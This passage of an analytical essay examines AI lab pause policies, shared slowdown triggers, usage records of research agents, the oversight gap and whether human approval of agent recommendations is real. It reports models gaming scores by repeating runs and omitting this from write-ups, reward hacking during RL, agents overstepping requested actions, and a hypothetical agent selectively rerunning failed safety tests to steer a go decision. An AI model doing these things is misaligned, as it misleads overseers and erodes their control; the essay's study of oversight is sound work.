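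It also argued that a promise to pause can make a company less honest with itself. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold meant very costly safeguards or even a halt, so everyone involved had a reason to conclude that it had not. Anthropic had found that tests often did not settle the question. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. When the evidence is this unclear, even conscientious reviewers may drift towards the conclusion that lets work continue without the extra safeguards.

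Some of the future safeguards also looked impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which concluded that protecting model weights from the most capable national intelligence agencies was not currently possible and would probably require government help. Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but it said this would have gone against the spirit of the policy.

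The old promise was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund found that the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly malicious developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version had a broader exception, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. In that case, Anthropic would also press the US government to act. The exception was in a footnote, and Anthropic did little to correct the impression that the promise was firm.

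Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to the change, and they still think it makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking the earlier promise would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps the attention of regulators. A pause would also have been a believable signal that the danger was serious, because it would have set the company back. A report in which Anthropic admits a high risk and then justifies going ahead will not have the same effect. They also worried that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without becoming any more open.

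They came to approve of the policy change, with reservations. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused under the old policy, and thought it would more likely have used the exception and argued that its models added little to the existing risk, even when they added a lot. They preferred a company that admits its limits and publishes its reasoning. But they thought Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on competitors, such as requiring board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability level. They also thought that if the real problem is that no company can stop alone, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

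OpenAI's pause partly tests Anthropic's argument. OpenAI stopped some of its most important training while its rivals carried on, and a few weeks later it released what it called its most capable model. It had also declared a threshold that it knew would be a burden. A leading company can therefore withstand a short, partial pause, at least once. The argument about rivals is much stronger for a year-long pause, which the August case barely tests. thezvi raises another doubt in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, noting that Amodei now accepts that a company can set a good example from second place. If that is right, Anthropic could fall somewhat behind without losing its influence on how others behave.

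Anthropic did not think it needed to follow OpenAI in August, saying that a pause on its most capable models would not be required if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. In April it had added a sentence to its policy that leaves it free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, and this became relevant in the autumn. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic disclosed in its stock market filing of 26 October that it had delayed pre-training of a new model by more than a month to protect the weights from theft. On 30 November Amodei said the delay was at least six weeks, from November to January, and gave better alignment as another reason.

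The post objected that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original start date or would see the new one, and that the company alone decides when its preparations are good enough. Its author still believed that a delay had happened, because a company risks legal trouble for false statements in a prospectus. That is a fair assessment. A voluntary pause like this can be real, but outsiders cannot tell whether it ended because the work was finished or because the company was tired of waiting.

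### Triggers that several labs could share

If the main obstacle to pausing is that rivals would continue, the obvious remedy is a trigger that applies to all of them. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In August Pachocki similarly said it was important to start building tools to coordinate such pacing across labs and countries. Under the letter's approach, governments would presumably decide together when to slow down. It is less clear what they would measure, because the tools the letter asked for would have to be developed before any trigger could be set.

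In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes the political obstacle by making Anthropic's argument on behalf of a country: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." His objection is weaker against building tools to check whether another country has slowed down than against using them, because having the tools doesn't commit anyone to slowing down first.

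Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, that labs must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He raised the possibility of checkpoints, which NDTV Profit described in *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. When a model reached a defined level of ability, the lab would need evidence of particular safety properties before developing it further or deploying it. This resembles the existing safety frameworks, except that all labs would use the same levels and standards of evidence. Amodei thought that governments might have to exempt such cooperation from competition law, and that any agreement with authoritarian countries would have to deal with secret cheating.

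*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes that labs wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on making AI more capable. Congress would impose the wait on every frontier lab, so no executive would have to decide whether to pause. Anthropic has voluntarily begun a 14-day version, which exempts alignment, security and safety work.

Counting the days requires a starting point and a list of forbidden uses. Labs often keep training a model after they start using it, so they could argue about when training ended. They would also have to separate capabilities research from safety research, and the two can be closely connected, as in Pachocki's hope of using better models to speed up alignment work. Tech Trenches pointed out that in the 14-day version, Anthropic makes this distinction itself.

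The wait would also slow progress by less than its length suggests. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), Gould and Bostock used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, to estimate the delay to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. They found that a 60-day wait before using each new model would delay ASI by about four months in total, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Labs would lose little because they could continue their research with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

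A much simpler calculation shows how this works. Suppose that each new model makes research *g* times as fast as its predecessor did, and that the lab must wait *w* days before using it. During the wait the lab works with the predecessor and gets 1/*g* as much done. Each new model therefore arrives later by

*w*(1 − 1/*g*) days.

If *g* is 1.3, a 60-day wait delays each model by about 14 days, and a 14-day wait delays it by about 3. If *g* is 2, the 60-day wait delays each model by 30 days. These figures hold as long as the lab needs more than *w* days to build the next model. The rule therefore has the most effect when AI is speeding up its own development fastest, and little effect when each model is only a bit more useful than the last. This fits Amodei's description of the rule as a "control rod".

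Amodei had written in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and Gould and Bostock's estimate is far below that. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, goes further in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, longer than any lead the United States has over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He does not say what evidence would change his mind, so nobody else could check whether the condition for stopping had been met.

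OpenAI has proposed limits on capability instead of a fixed wait. On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested that labs agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The labs would raise the limits over time, and to pass each one a lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. Pachocki's suggested measure is perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text. For a text of *N* words, where the model gave the word that actually came next a probability of *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, it is

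perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*),

with *n* equal to *N*. If the model gives every correct word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. If it improves to one in eight, its perplexity falls to 8. A limit would be a perplexity below which no lab could go without showing its safeguards.

Measuring a model's capabilities with a single number, such as perplexity, is attractive because labs have struggled to decide whether a model matches a mid-career engineer. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic took the idea seriously enough to publish Anthropic's figures and offer to collaborate. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning.

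Astra suggests that he is right about the last point. The run that OpenAI held back in August was an RL run, which trains a model to complete tasks and need not improve its predictions of text, so a perplexity limit might have let it go ahead. RL was also the stage at which OpenAI had accidentally rewarded agents for exploiting weaknesses in their environments, so a rule that encourages more RL could increase the danger. In pre-training runs, perplexity might still be useful as one of several triggers. The labs would also have to agree on who judges whether the safeguards are adequate. If each lab judged its own, restarts across the industry would have the same weakness as OpenAI's in August.

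### Writing a rule that people can use

A lab can write most of a pause rule before it needs one, without waiting for its rivals. It should choose a trigger that does not require certainty. Suppose a pause costs $500 million, and going ahead with a Critical model before the safeguards are ready carries a one in twenty chance of $200 billion in damage. The expected damage from a Critical model is then $10 billion, so if the pause would prevent it, pausing makes sense whenever the chance that the model is Critical exceeds 5 per cent. OpenAI's "cannot rule out" was a reasonable trigger by this standard. A serious incident should also be a trigger, because a lab can lose control of a model that has not crossed any capability threshold.

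A pause should cover all training and internal use of the model and its successors, with written exceptions. The exceptions should include tests and small experiments meant to find out whether work can safely resume, but these need a limit on compute. Otherwise a lab could split a large run into several smaller ones and call each one an experiment.

Stopping work on a model should be easier than restarting it. A lab can correct a mistaken pause the next day, with some loss of time and money, but it may be unable to undo the harm from a mistaken restart. So the staff who monitor a model should be able to pause it on their own authority, as OpenAI's on-call teams now can. A restart should need approval from both a named executive and someone whose pay and targets do not depend on the schedule. The executive should not be able to replace that person during the pause.

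The lab should write down the conditions for restarting no later than the day the pause begins. A condition such as "better evidence of alignment" is too vague, because almost any result could be said to meet it. A usable condition gives the test, the required score and the number of attempts allowed. For example, the model might have to complete 1,000 trials that were not part of its training without trying to leave the test environment. That result would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, so the lab should decide beforehand whether this is low enough for a run involving millions of trials. If people learn during the pause that a condition was badly chosen, they should be free to change it, provided they record the old version, the new one and the reason.

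The lab should publish the dates work stopped and restarted, the share of compute affected, the names of the people who decided, and the results they relied on. It may have to leave out details that would help an attacker. An outside assessor with access to the usage records could then confirm that the paused runs stopped, without making any judgement about alignment.

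## What usage records show about who directs the research

When OpenAI claimed that people still set its research priorities, it also published months of data on how its researchers use agents. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have released similar figures. These records mostly cover running time, spending, lines of code and finished tasks, which software can log automatically. Decisions are harder to log, so readers have to use the other figures to infer who made them.

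### OpenAI's agents and their hours

In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time by an AI agent. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converted the ratio into 24.8 hours of agent time for each eight-hour human day. Before June, the organisation's agents had run for fewer hours in total than its people worked. The total includes agents running side by side and subagents, which an agent starts to help it. If an agent working on a bug starts five subagents to try different fixes, and all six run for an hour, the total rises by six hours even if only one fix works.

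By this measure agents supply 3.1 ÷ 4.1, or about 76 per cent, of all workdays, but that isn't enough to work out their share of the decisions. Two researchers can both have a ratio of about 3 agent workdays to 1 human workday and differ in how much they decide. One might make every important choice by designing a test in ten minutes and leaving three agents to run it all day, while the other asks the same agents what to test next, accepts the answer and makes hardly any of the choices.

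OpenAI also reports how much agent use would cost at the prices it charges outside developers. Willison (2026) read the median researcher's daily figure off OpenAI's chart as close to zero in February and about $150 in June. It then rose quickly, according to OpenAI's two reports and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*:

| Daily use at list prices | Mid-August | September | October |
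|---|---|---|---|
| Median researcher | over $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile | over $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |

In a group of 100 researchers with October's figures, the ten heaviest users would direct at least $230,000 worth of agent work a day, and the fifty lightest would direct at most $120,000 worth, about half as much. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure, so some of the light users may have little reason to run agents. An auditor checking how well people supervise agents at OpenAI should still start with the heaviest users.

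### What the agents do

OpenAI sorted the agents' output by the Epoch AI scheme, whose six phases run from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. It measured the output in tokens, the fragments of text that a model writes. In January the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs. Attendance fell at the office hours that several teams held for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. High-level planning remained "a minimal fraction" of the agents' output.

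The small share for planning supports OpenAI's claim, but less than it seems to, because an important decision can take very few words. An agent might write a million tokens in a week, including a 1,000-token memo recommending which of three projects should get the chips. If the research lead adopts the memo, the agent has settled the week's most important question with 0.1 per cent of its output. Agents can also influence decisions through work in other categories. For example, choosing which experiments to report probably counts as analysis.

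OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge how often agents succeeded. It grouped tasks by how long a person would need to do them, and included only those whose outcome it could determine. A choice between two research programmes rarely has a clear outcome within a few months, so the success rates mostly cover work whose aim someone had already set.

In its November update, OpenAI estimated that agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own in October, up from 23 per cent in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 per cent of those that involved launching them, and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

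OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Such a change could greatly affect the overall success rate even if the agents did not improve. If half of a team's tasks were monitoring and half were the hardest kind of coding, agents with these success rates would complete 52 per cent overall. If monitoring grew to three quarters of the tasks, they would complete about 66 per cent.

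### The research intern and the source of ideas

OpenAI's research intern is supposed to manage some tasks that last days, but the success rates the company highlighted in November only cover tasks of up to eight hours. Agents working unaided still failed to complete about two thirds of the longest of those tasks. These results are consistent with the September announcement, because its definition of the intern allows human help and requires only that the system *can* carry out such tasks, without specifying how often it must succeed.

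In the November report, according to Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career human engineer and a 2024 model. This comparison closely follows OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement. The sample is small, a preference is weaker evidence than a measured effect, and the question presumably concerned a later model than the one OpenAI rated below High in September. Still, the answers concern usefulness to researchers, as the threshold does, and OpenAI would need good evidence to rate the newer model below High.

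OpenAI also asked researchers where the main ideas behind its recent models came from, which bears much more directly on who directs the work. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, pre-training researchers credited people with every core idea they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said the main idea was his own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. For both models, researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named.

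These researchers may have understated what Codex contributed, because people tend to remember their own part in a conversation better than anyone else's and because they were describing their work to their employer. The change between two models released less than three months apart is therefore worth taking seriously, although it rests on a few interviews. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

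Researchers also depend heavily on the agents. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) describes a survey that asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30 per cent of its compute. Staff who value the agents this much may find it hard to restrict them when a warning is ambiguous.

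### A decision that the records do show

OpenAI's September report shows the effect of one human decision. On 7 August the company restricted work with Astra because of the model's possible cyber abilities. In the following week, the share of chips given to Astra-class models in the RL workloads OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2 per cent. The chips given to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the loss.

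These percentages imply that Astra-class work had been using about a quarter of the chips in those workloads, and that total use fell by only about 2 per cent. The restriction changed what the organisation worked on but hardly reduced the amount of RL work. OpenAI had anecdotal reports of researchers finding other uses for the chips, so management seems to have decided what had to stop and let researchers choose much of the replacement work. The records do not show how many of the replacement projects were proposed by agents.

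### Google DeepMind's 88 per cent

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), which gives the most detailed account of the figures, reports that AI wrote more than 75 per cent of the lab's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes.

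The 88 per cent is the share of pull requests (proposed sets of changes to a program) that staff did not delegate entirely to an agent in September. The fully delegated share had risen from 7.5 per cent in April to 11.9 per cent. A person reviews every change before release, including the fully delegated ones.

The two percentages are compatible because one is a share of code and the other is a share of changes. If an agent writes all of one 100-line change and 75 lines of each of nine others the same length, AI has written 77.5 per cent of the code, and a person has contributed to 90 per cent of the changes. Those contributions may range from renaming a variable to rethinking the whole design. The 88 per cent can't be compared with OpenAI's success rates either, since a pull request might take ten minutes or a week.

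According to the same account, the report found that people remain central in choosing research directions, designing experiments and diagnosing training problems. It drew on a survey of 12 senior leaders and specialists, who know the work well but have an obvious interest in believing that their judgement matters. An internal index based on 92 tests, which provided a check on their view of the pace, had risen by 0.118 points a month since 1 April, compared with 0.091 before. That is about 30 per cent faster, but the difference is not statistically significant.

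Six weeks later the lab's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression when he told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was driving the recent gains in Google's models, as Mathur (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*. He added that Google would keep human oversight because of the risk of losing control. He gave no figure for the effect in the interview, according to unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026).

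Google released more models between the report and the interview, so both statements could be true. But the lab also had different incentives each time. A finding of substantial acceleration in a safety report would have brought Google closer to its own threshold for automated AI research. In a newspaper interview about competition with OpenAI and Anthropic, the same finding makes the company look strong. Kavukcuoglu gave no number, so the October report is the better evidence, though it only covers the period up to September.

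Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in October that the company was "pretty far from the end state" of recursive self-improvement, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. He also called the share of code that AI writes a "meaningless" measure, because AI now influences every part of Google's code. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) reported that this share had risen at Google from 25 per cent in 2024 to 75 per cent in April 2026. The share was informative while many engineers still wrote code by hand, but it can't rise much further, and it never measured who decided what to build.

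### Anthropic's code and its staff's estimates

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before. The company called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. In a March poll of 130 employees from its research teams, the median estimate was about four times as much output with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI.

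METR (2026) calculated how much more an engineer would get done overall if each new line of code were as good as an old one. In the simplest version of the calculation, work consists of coding and everything else, and AI speeds up only the coding. If coding used to take a share *β* of the working day and code output rises by a factor *M*, total output rises by

*M*^*β*.

If *M* is 8 and *β* is one half, output rises by a factor of 2.83. The fourfold gain that the staff estimated would require that coding took up two thirds of the workday before AI, or that AI helps with other work too. Anthropic's two figures are therefore roughly consistent, as long as the new code is as good as the old.

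Neither figure measures how independently the models work. An engineer could get four times as much done by directing a model closely or by leaving it alone for days. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic has also surveyed staff about autonomy. The company asked them whether its model Claude Opus 4.5 could completely automate a junior researcher, and has since found this harder to judge.

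The eightfold increase in code raises a problem for oversight. An engineer who once spent an hour a day reviewing colleagues' code would need eight hours at the same speed. Either engineers now read faster, AI does some of the reviewing, or people read a smaller share of the code.

### How much can people check?

A similar calculation works for OpenAI. If agents work *r* days for each human workday, and checking takes a fraction *c* of the time the agents spent, full review takes *r* × *c* of each human workday. At 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, review takes 31 per cent of the day if *c* is 10 per cent, and the whole day if *c* is about 32 per cent.

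Infobae reports that agent use had grown by November to 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times the May figure. That is about 8 per working day for someone who works five days a week.

| Agent-workdays per human workday | Share of the day if checking takes 5% as long | Share of the day if checking takes 10% as long | Checking time that fills the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 16% | 31% | 32% |
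| 8 | 40% | 80% | 12.5% |

At the newer figure, even fairly quick checks would leave little time for anything else. Some researchers have a heavier load than average. By mid-October, more than a tenth of all the researchers were running at least 16 agents at once at their daily peak. Anyone who kept 16 agents running for a full eight-hour day could spend only 30 minutes on each agent's work, even if they did nothing else.

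These estimates assume complete review, which would not be a sensible use of a researcher's time. Agents spend much of their time on failed attempts that nobody needs to read, or on monitoring uneventful training runs. Automated tests catch some mistakes, and a person can often check a result without following every step. But checking can also take longer than the work, because an agent can spend minutes writing a program that takes a person an hour to understand. A team in Google's Office of the CTO found that the bottleneck had moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it. According to Google Cloud, one of the team's proposed changes was too large for any single reviewer to grasp in full.

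Oversight depends on which work people choose to check. A researcher with two hours for review can spend them on the three results that will determine the next large run, or on whatever finished most recently. If an agent also writes the summary she chooses from, she needs a way to find important results that it left out.

### The oversight gap

Chan and colleagues call the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets the oversight gap:

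oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved.

Oversight here means understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. The oversight people achieve is different from oversight capacity, which includes the expertise, staff and tools available. A lab can have plenty of capacity and leave it unused because review takes time or money.

A hypothetical team's agents produce 100 results a month that need a careful check. The team can check 120 and checks all 100, so the gap is zero. A year later, the agents produce 300 such results a month. Better tools have doubled the team's capacity to 240, but with a deadline approaching it checks only 150. The team is checking 50% more results than a year earlier, but the gap has grown to 150 unchecked results. A lab that reported only the number of reviews, or the quality of its tools, would appear to be improving.

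Automation can make research easier to oversee. Agents leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor them continuously, which human staff would not accept. AI can help check the work, and more capable systems may make fewer mistakes. But agents also produce more work to check, and their results may be harder to understand. Researchers who no longer write code may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors, and a company may employ fewer of them. Faster progress also makes each decision more consequential, since the next model approved could be a much larger jump in ability. A company could spend the time that agents save on oversight, but it could equally spend it on more capabilities research, which increases the need for oversight.

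Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of automated AI research and its effects. Five are especially useful for finding out who is in control:

| Record | What the lab would log | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI produced the options, supplied the analysis, drafted the memo or made a recommendation that people adopted almost unchanged | Among the easiest to start |
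| Researchers' time | Hours spent directing agents, reviewing their output and doing other research work | Among the easiest to start |
| Permission lists | What agents may do without approval, and what kind of approval other actions need | Among the easiest to start |
| Attempts to subvert the research | What the AI system did, how staff found out, how serious it was and whether it seemed deliberate | More |
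| Defects in AI-generated work | How closely people reviewed each output, what was wrong with it, and when somebody noticed | The most |

The record of high-stakes decisions would be the best test of OpenAI's claim. Chan and colleagues suggest adding a short survey to approvals that labs already require, such as the sign-off for a training run. It would include a question about how people oversaw the AI system involved. Such a record would also be useful at the top of a company. Pichai has said he uses AI to follow Google's model development and internal discussions. This may be a good way for a busy chief executive to stay informed, but it gives an AI system some influence over what he notices.

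The answers would still be subjective, and researchers might protect their reputations by understating how much AI contributed. The defect record would be a partial check. If serious faults became more common in work that people had supposedly reviewed, the lab would have reason to doubt the reviews. Counts of subversion are harder to interpret, because a low number could mean that the agents behave well or that they are good at hiding what they do. A lab can investigate this by telling an AI system to sabotage research in an isolated copy of its working environment and measuring how often the lab's monitors notice.

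Companies have the most reason to keep the most informative records private. Chan and colleagues rate the survey of high-stakes decisions as highly sensitive because it could reveal a lab's strategy. They rate records of defects and subversion as moderately to highly sensitive. They suggest giving some of these measures only to auditors or selected officials, or combining figures from across the industry. An industry average would help governments follow the trend, but it could hide one lab where people had largely stopped checking.

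### What an outsider would need

The main weakness of all these figures, as with the research-intern announcement, is that the companies measure themselves. They also have a commercial interest in the results. Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, cited the 3.1 agent-workdays figure in her post about customers and revenue. The number helps sell agents, and the accompanying statement that people remain in charge reassures customers and regulators.

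OpenAI's agent time grew by about 160 per cent between the September and November reports, assuming a five-day week. Comparing the reported figures directly, 3.1 workdays in September and 5.7 in November, gives growth of only about 80 per cent, because the first is per human workday and the second is per calendar day.

A longer report does not necessarily solve this problem. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi went through Google DeepMind's 217-page safety report and often could not tell what the scores meant. He also found that the report sometimes changed which older model it compared Argon with, so that Argon always came out ahead. METR (2026) also identified a bias towards reporting successes in accounts of what AI has contributed to research.

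OpenAI wants the law to require labs to publish their progress towards recursive self-improvement. This would help most if the law also fixed the definitions, so that a company could not change how it calculates a figure from one report to the next. To check the agent-time figures, an assessor would need the raw logs, with idle time and subagents listed separately. To check the success rates, the assessor could read a random sample of sessions, including those OpenAI excluded as uncertain, and compare their own judgements with the classifier's. Repeating a fixed set of tasks every few months would show how much of any improvement came from the agents themselves.

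Checking the quality of human review requires re-examining work that people have already approved. If an assessor with inside access found serious faults in ten of 200 approved outputs chosen at random, about 5 per cent of all approved work would probably have such faults. The assessor could then compare outputs that people had read closely with those they had only glanced at.

For a large decision, such as starting a training run, the assessor would need the agent's original proposal, the options it rejected, the version that reached the research lead, and any changes the lead made. If the final decision matches the agent's first recommendation, the assessor should ask the lead what would have changed their mind. Controlled tests of research judgement could then help show whether the lead was right to agree.

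## Testing whether human approval is a real decision

A research lead who accepts an agent's first recommendation may have judged it carefully or only signed it, and the record can look the same in both cases. Control usually passes to an AI system through steps that each save time. People let it pick the options, then summarise the evidence, then recommend a decision. Its recommendations turn out well, and after a few months people accept nearly all of them.

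### A go or no-go meeting

Suppose a lab has to decide whether to start a six-week RL run. A week before the meeting, an engineer asks an agent to test the current checkpoint and draft the paperwork. The agent runs 40 safety tests, and four results come back above the warning level. It reruns those four, gets three results below the level, and reports the latest result for each test, so its memo lists 39 passes and one marginal failure. The agent offers three options: start now, start with closer monitoring, or wait six weeks and repeat every test. It recommends starting with closer monitoring.

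Seven people meet for half an hour. One asks about the marginal failure. The engineer puts the question to the agent, which replies within a minute that monitoring would catch the behaviour. Someone else wants weekly reports instead of monthly ones. The research lead adds this to the draft and signs it.

Every sentence in the memo is true, and the lead could have refused to sign. But the agent had already made the most important choice when it reran only the tests that had failed. If the checkpoint fails a test half the time, this procedure records a failure only a quarter of the time. The memo also left out the option of a three-day run to check whether the four warnings were noise, which a worried engineer might have proposed. An auditor might take the change to weekly reports as a sign of real deliberation, although it didn't affect whether the run went ahead.

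People could have kept control of this decision without redoing the agent's work. The lead could have set the rule for repeated tests before any results came in. Someone could have read the raw logs for the four warnings, which might have taken twenty minutes. Everyone at the meeting could have written down their own view of the results before reading the recommendation.

### Can AI choose research well?

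How much a weak approval matters depends partly on how good the advice is. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured one part of research judgement separately from coding skill. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same second agent always wrote and ran the code. Each of the eight tasks set a fixed AI research problem and allowed 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, had at least two attempt each task under the same conditions, and used the best attempt as the standard.

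Claude Opus 5.5, which refused one of the tasks, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, so it needed roughly less than half the computing time to reach the same score. The margin is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so any finding about what AI cannot yet choose well may soon be out of date.

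Every TasteVal task came with a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, though with so few tasks this could be chance. They also found no genuinely new component in 540 of the models' final submissions. The experts' submissions contained none either, so the tasks may not have called for invention. The models were worse than the best experts at telling a real gain from noise. Strong experts first measured how much identical runs differed and later ignored any improvement smaller than that difference, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

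*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test, in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, or 35 per cent on a generous count that ignores how much its method slowed training. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

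The models' write-ups are more worrying than their scores for anyone who approves research. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better result, and their transcripts show they recognised that this would inflate the score. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only briefly, and Sol's omitted them. Both also exaggerated how new their methods were. A manager who read only the write-ups could easily have given more compute to a method that did very little. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues more generally that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, and need to supervise the work as it happens.

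Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers graded the agents' results as they would submissions to a leading conference, and rejected both with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents had done all the engineering, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ideas. But they dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. When its AI reviewer kept recommending rejection, the agent added caveats, though a good researcher might have started again. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to inflate the results, so misleading write-ups like those in Epoch AI's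 experiment don't appear every time, but they are still a risk to check for.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written work. They might also have preferred their own way of answering the question. However, the AI reviewers raised many of the same objections, which is some evidence that the rejections were fair.

### Why the results differ

The use of newer models accounts for only part of the difference. Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote the two rejected papers, scored 0.84 on TasteVal, not far below the best experts. It can apparently choose experiments almost as efficiently as a good researcher when someone else has chosen the problem and how to score it, and still fail to produce an acceptable paper.

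In TasteVal, a model could try an idea, see the score and adjust. Epoch AI's models also had a score, but adjusting known methods did not get them close to the target. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer and when an approach had failed. TasteVal compared the models with experts who worked within the same 40 hours of computing, while the other two experiments compared AI with research that people had already chosen to write up, which leaves out human projects that failed.

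A go or no-go meeting is more like the case of the rejected papers than like TasteVal, because someone has to judge whether the evidence is good enough without a score that settles the question. An AI's success at picking the next experiment is therefore weak evidence that its advice on whether to start a large run is reliable.

Choosing which problems deserve work is harder still to test, and TasteVal does not test it. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with the papers that researchers in the same areas went on to publish. The agents scored about 26 per cent of the human level on matching the work those papers cited, and 18 per cent on matching their ideas. These scores measure agreement with other researchers, but an unusual proposal could sometimes be better.

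Experts also disagree with each other. Anthropic looked for cases on which people agree when it built a test from 92 pairs of safety research proposals, but it estimates that human researchers agree with the test's preferred answers only 77 per cent of the time. Asking a second AI to settle such disagreements may not help much. *rTaste* (2026) cites studies in which AI judges matched experts' preferences only partially, or little better than chance.

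### How well people review AI's work

Psychologists have long studied automation bias, which is excessive reliance on automated advice. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which drew on studies from aviation, medicine and the military and attributed the bias to how people divide their attention. Recent experiments examine the same problem with language models and agents.

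*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without software backgrounds as they supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action. A second relied on an AI reviewer, and a third set rules in advance for whether the system should allow, refuse or ask about each type of action.

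| Who controlled the agent | Share of excessive actions stopped |
|---|---|
| People judging every action | about 60% |
| AI reviewer | about 54% |
| People who had set rules in advance | about 40% |

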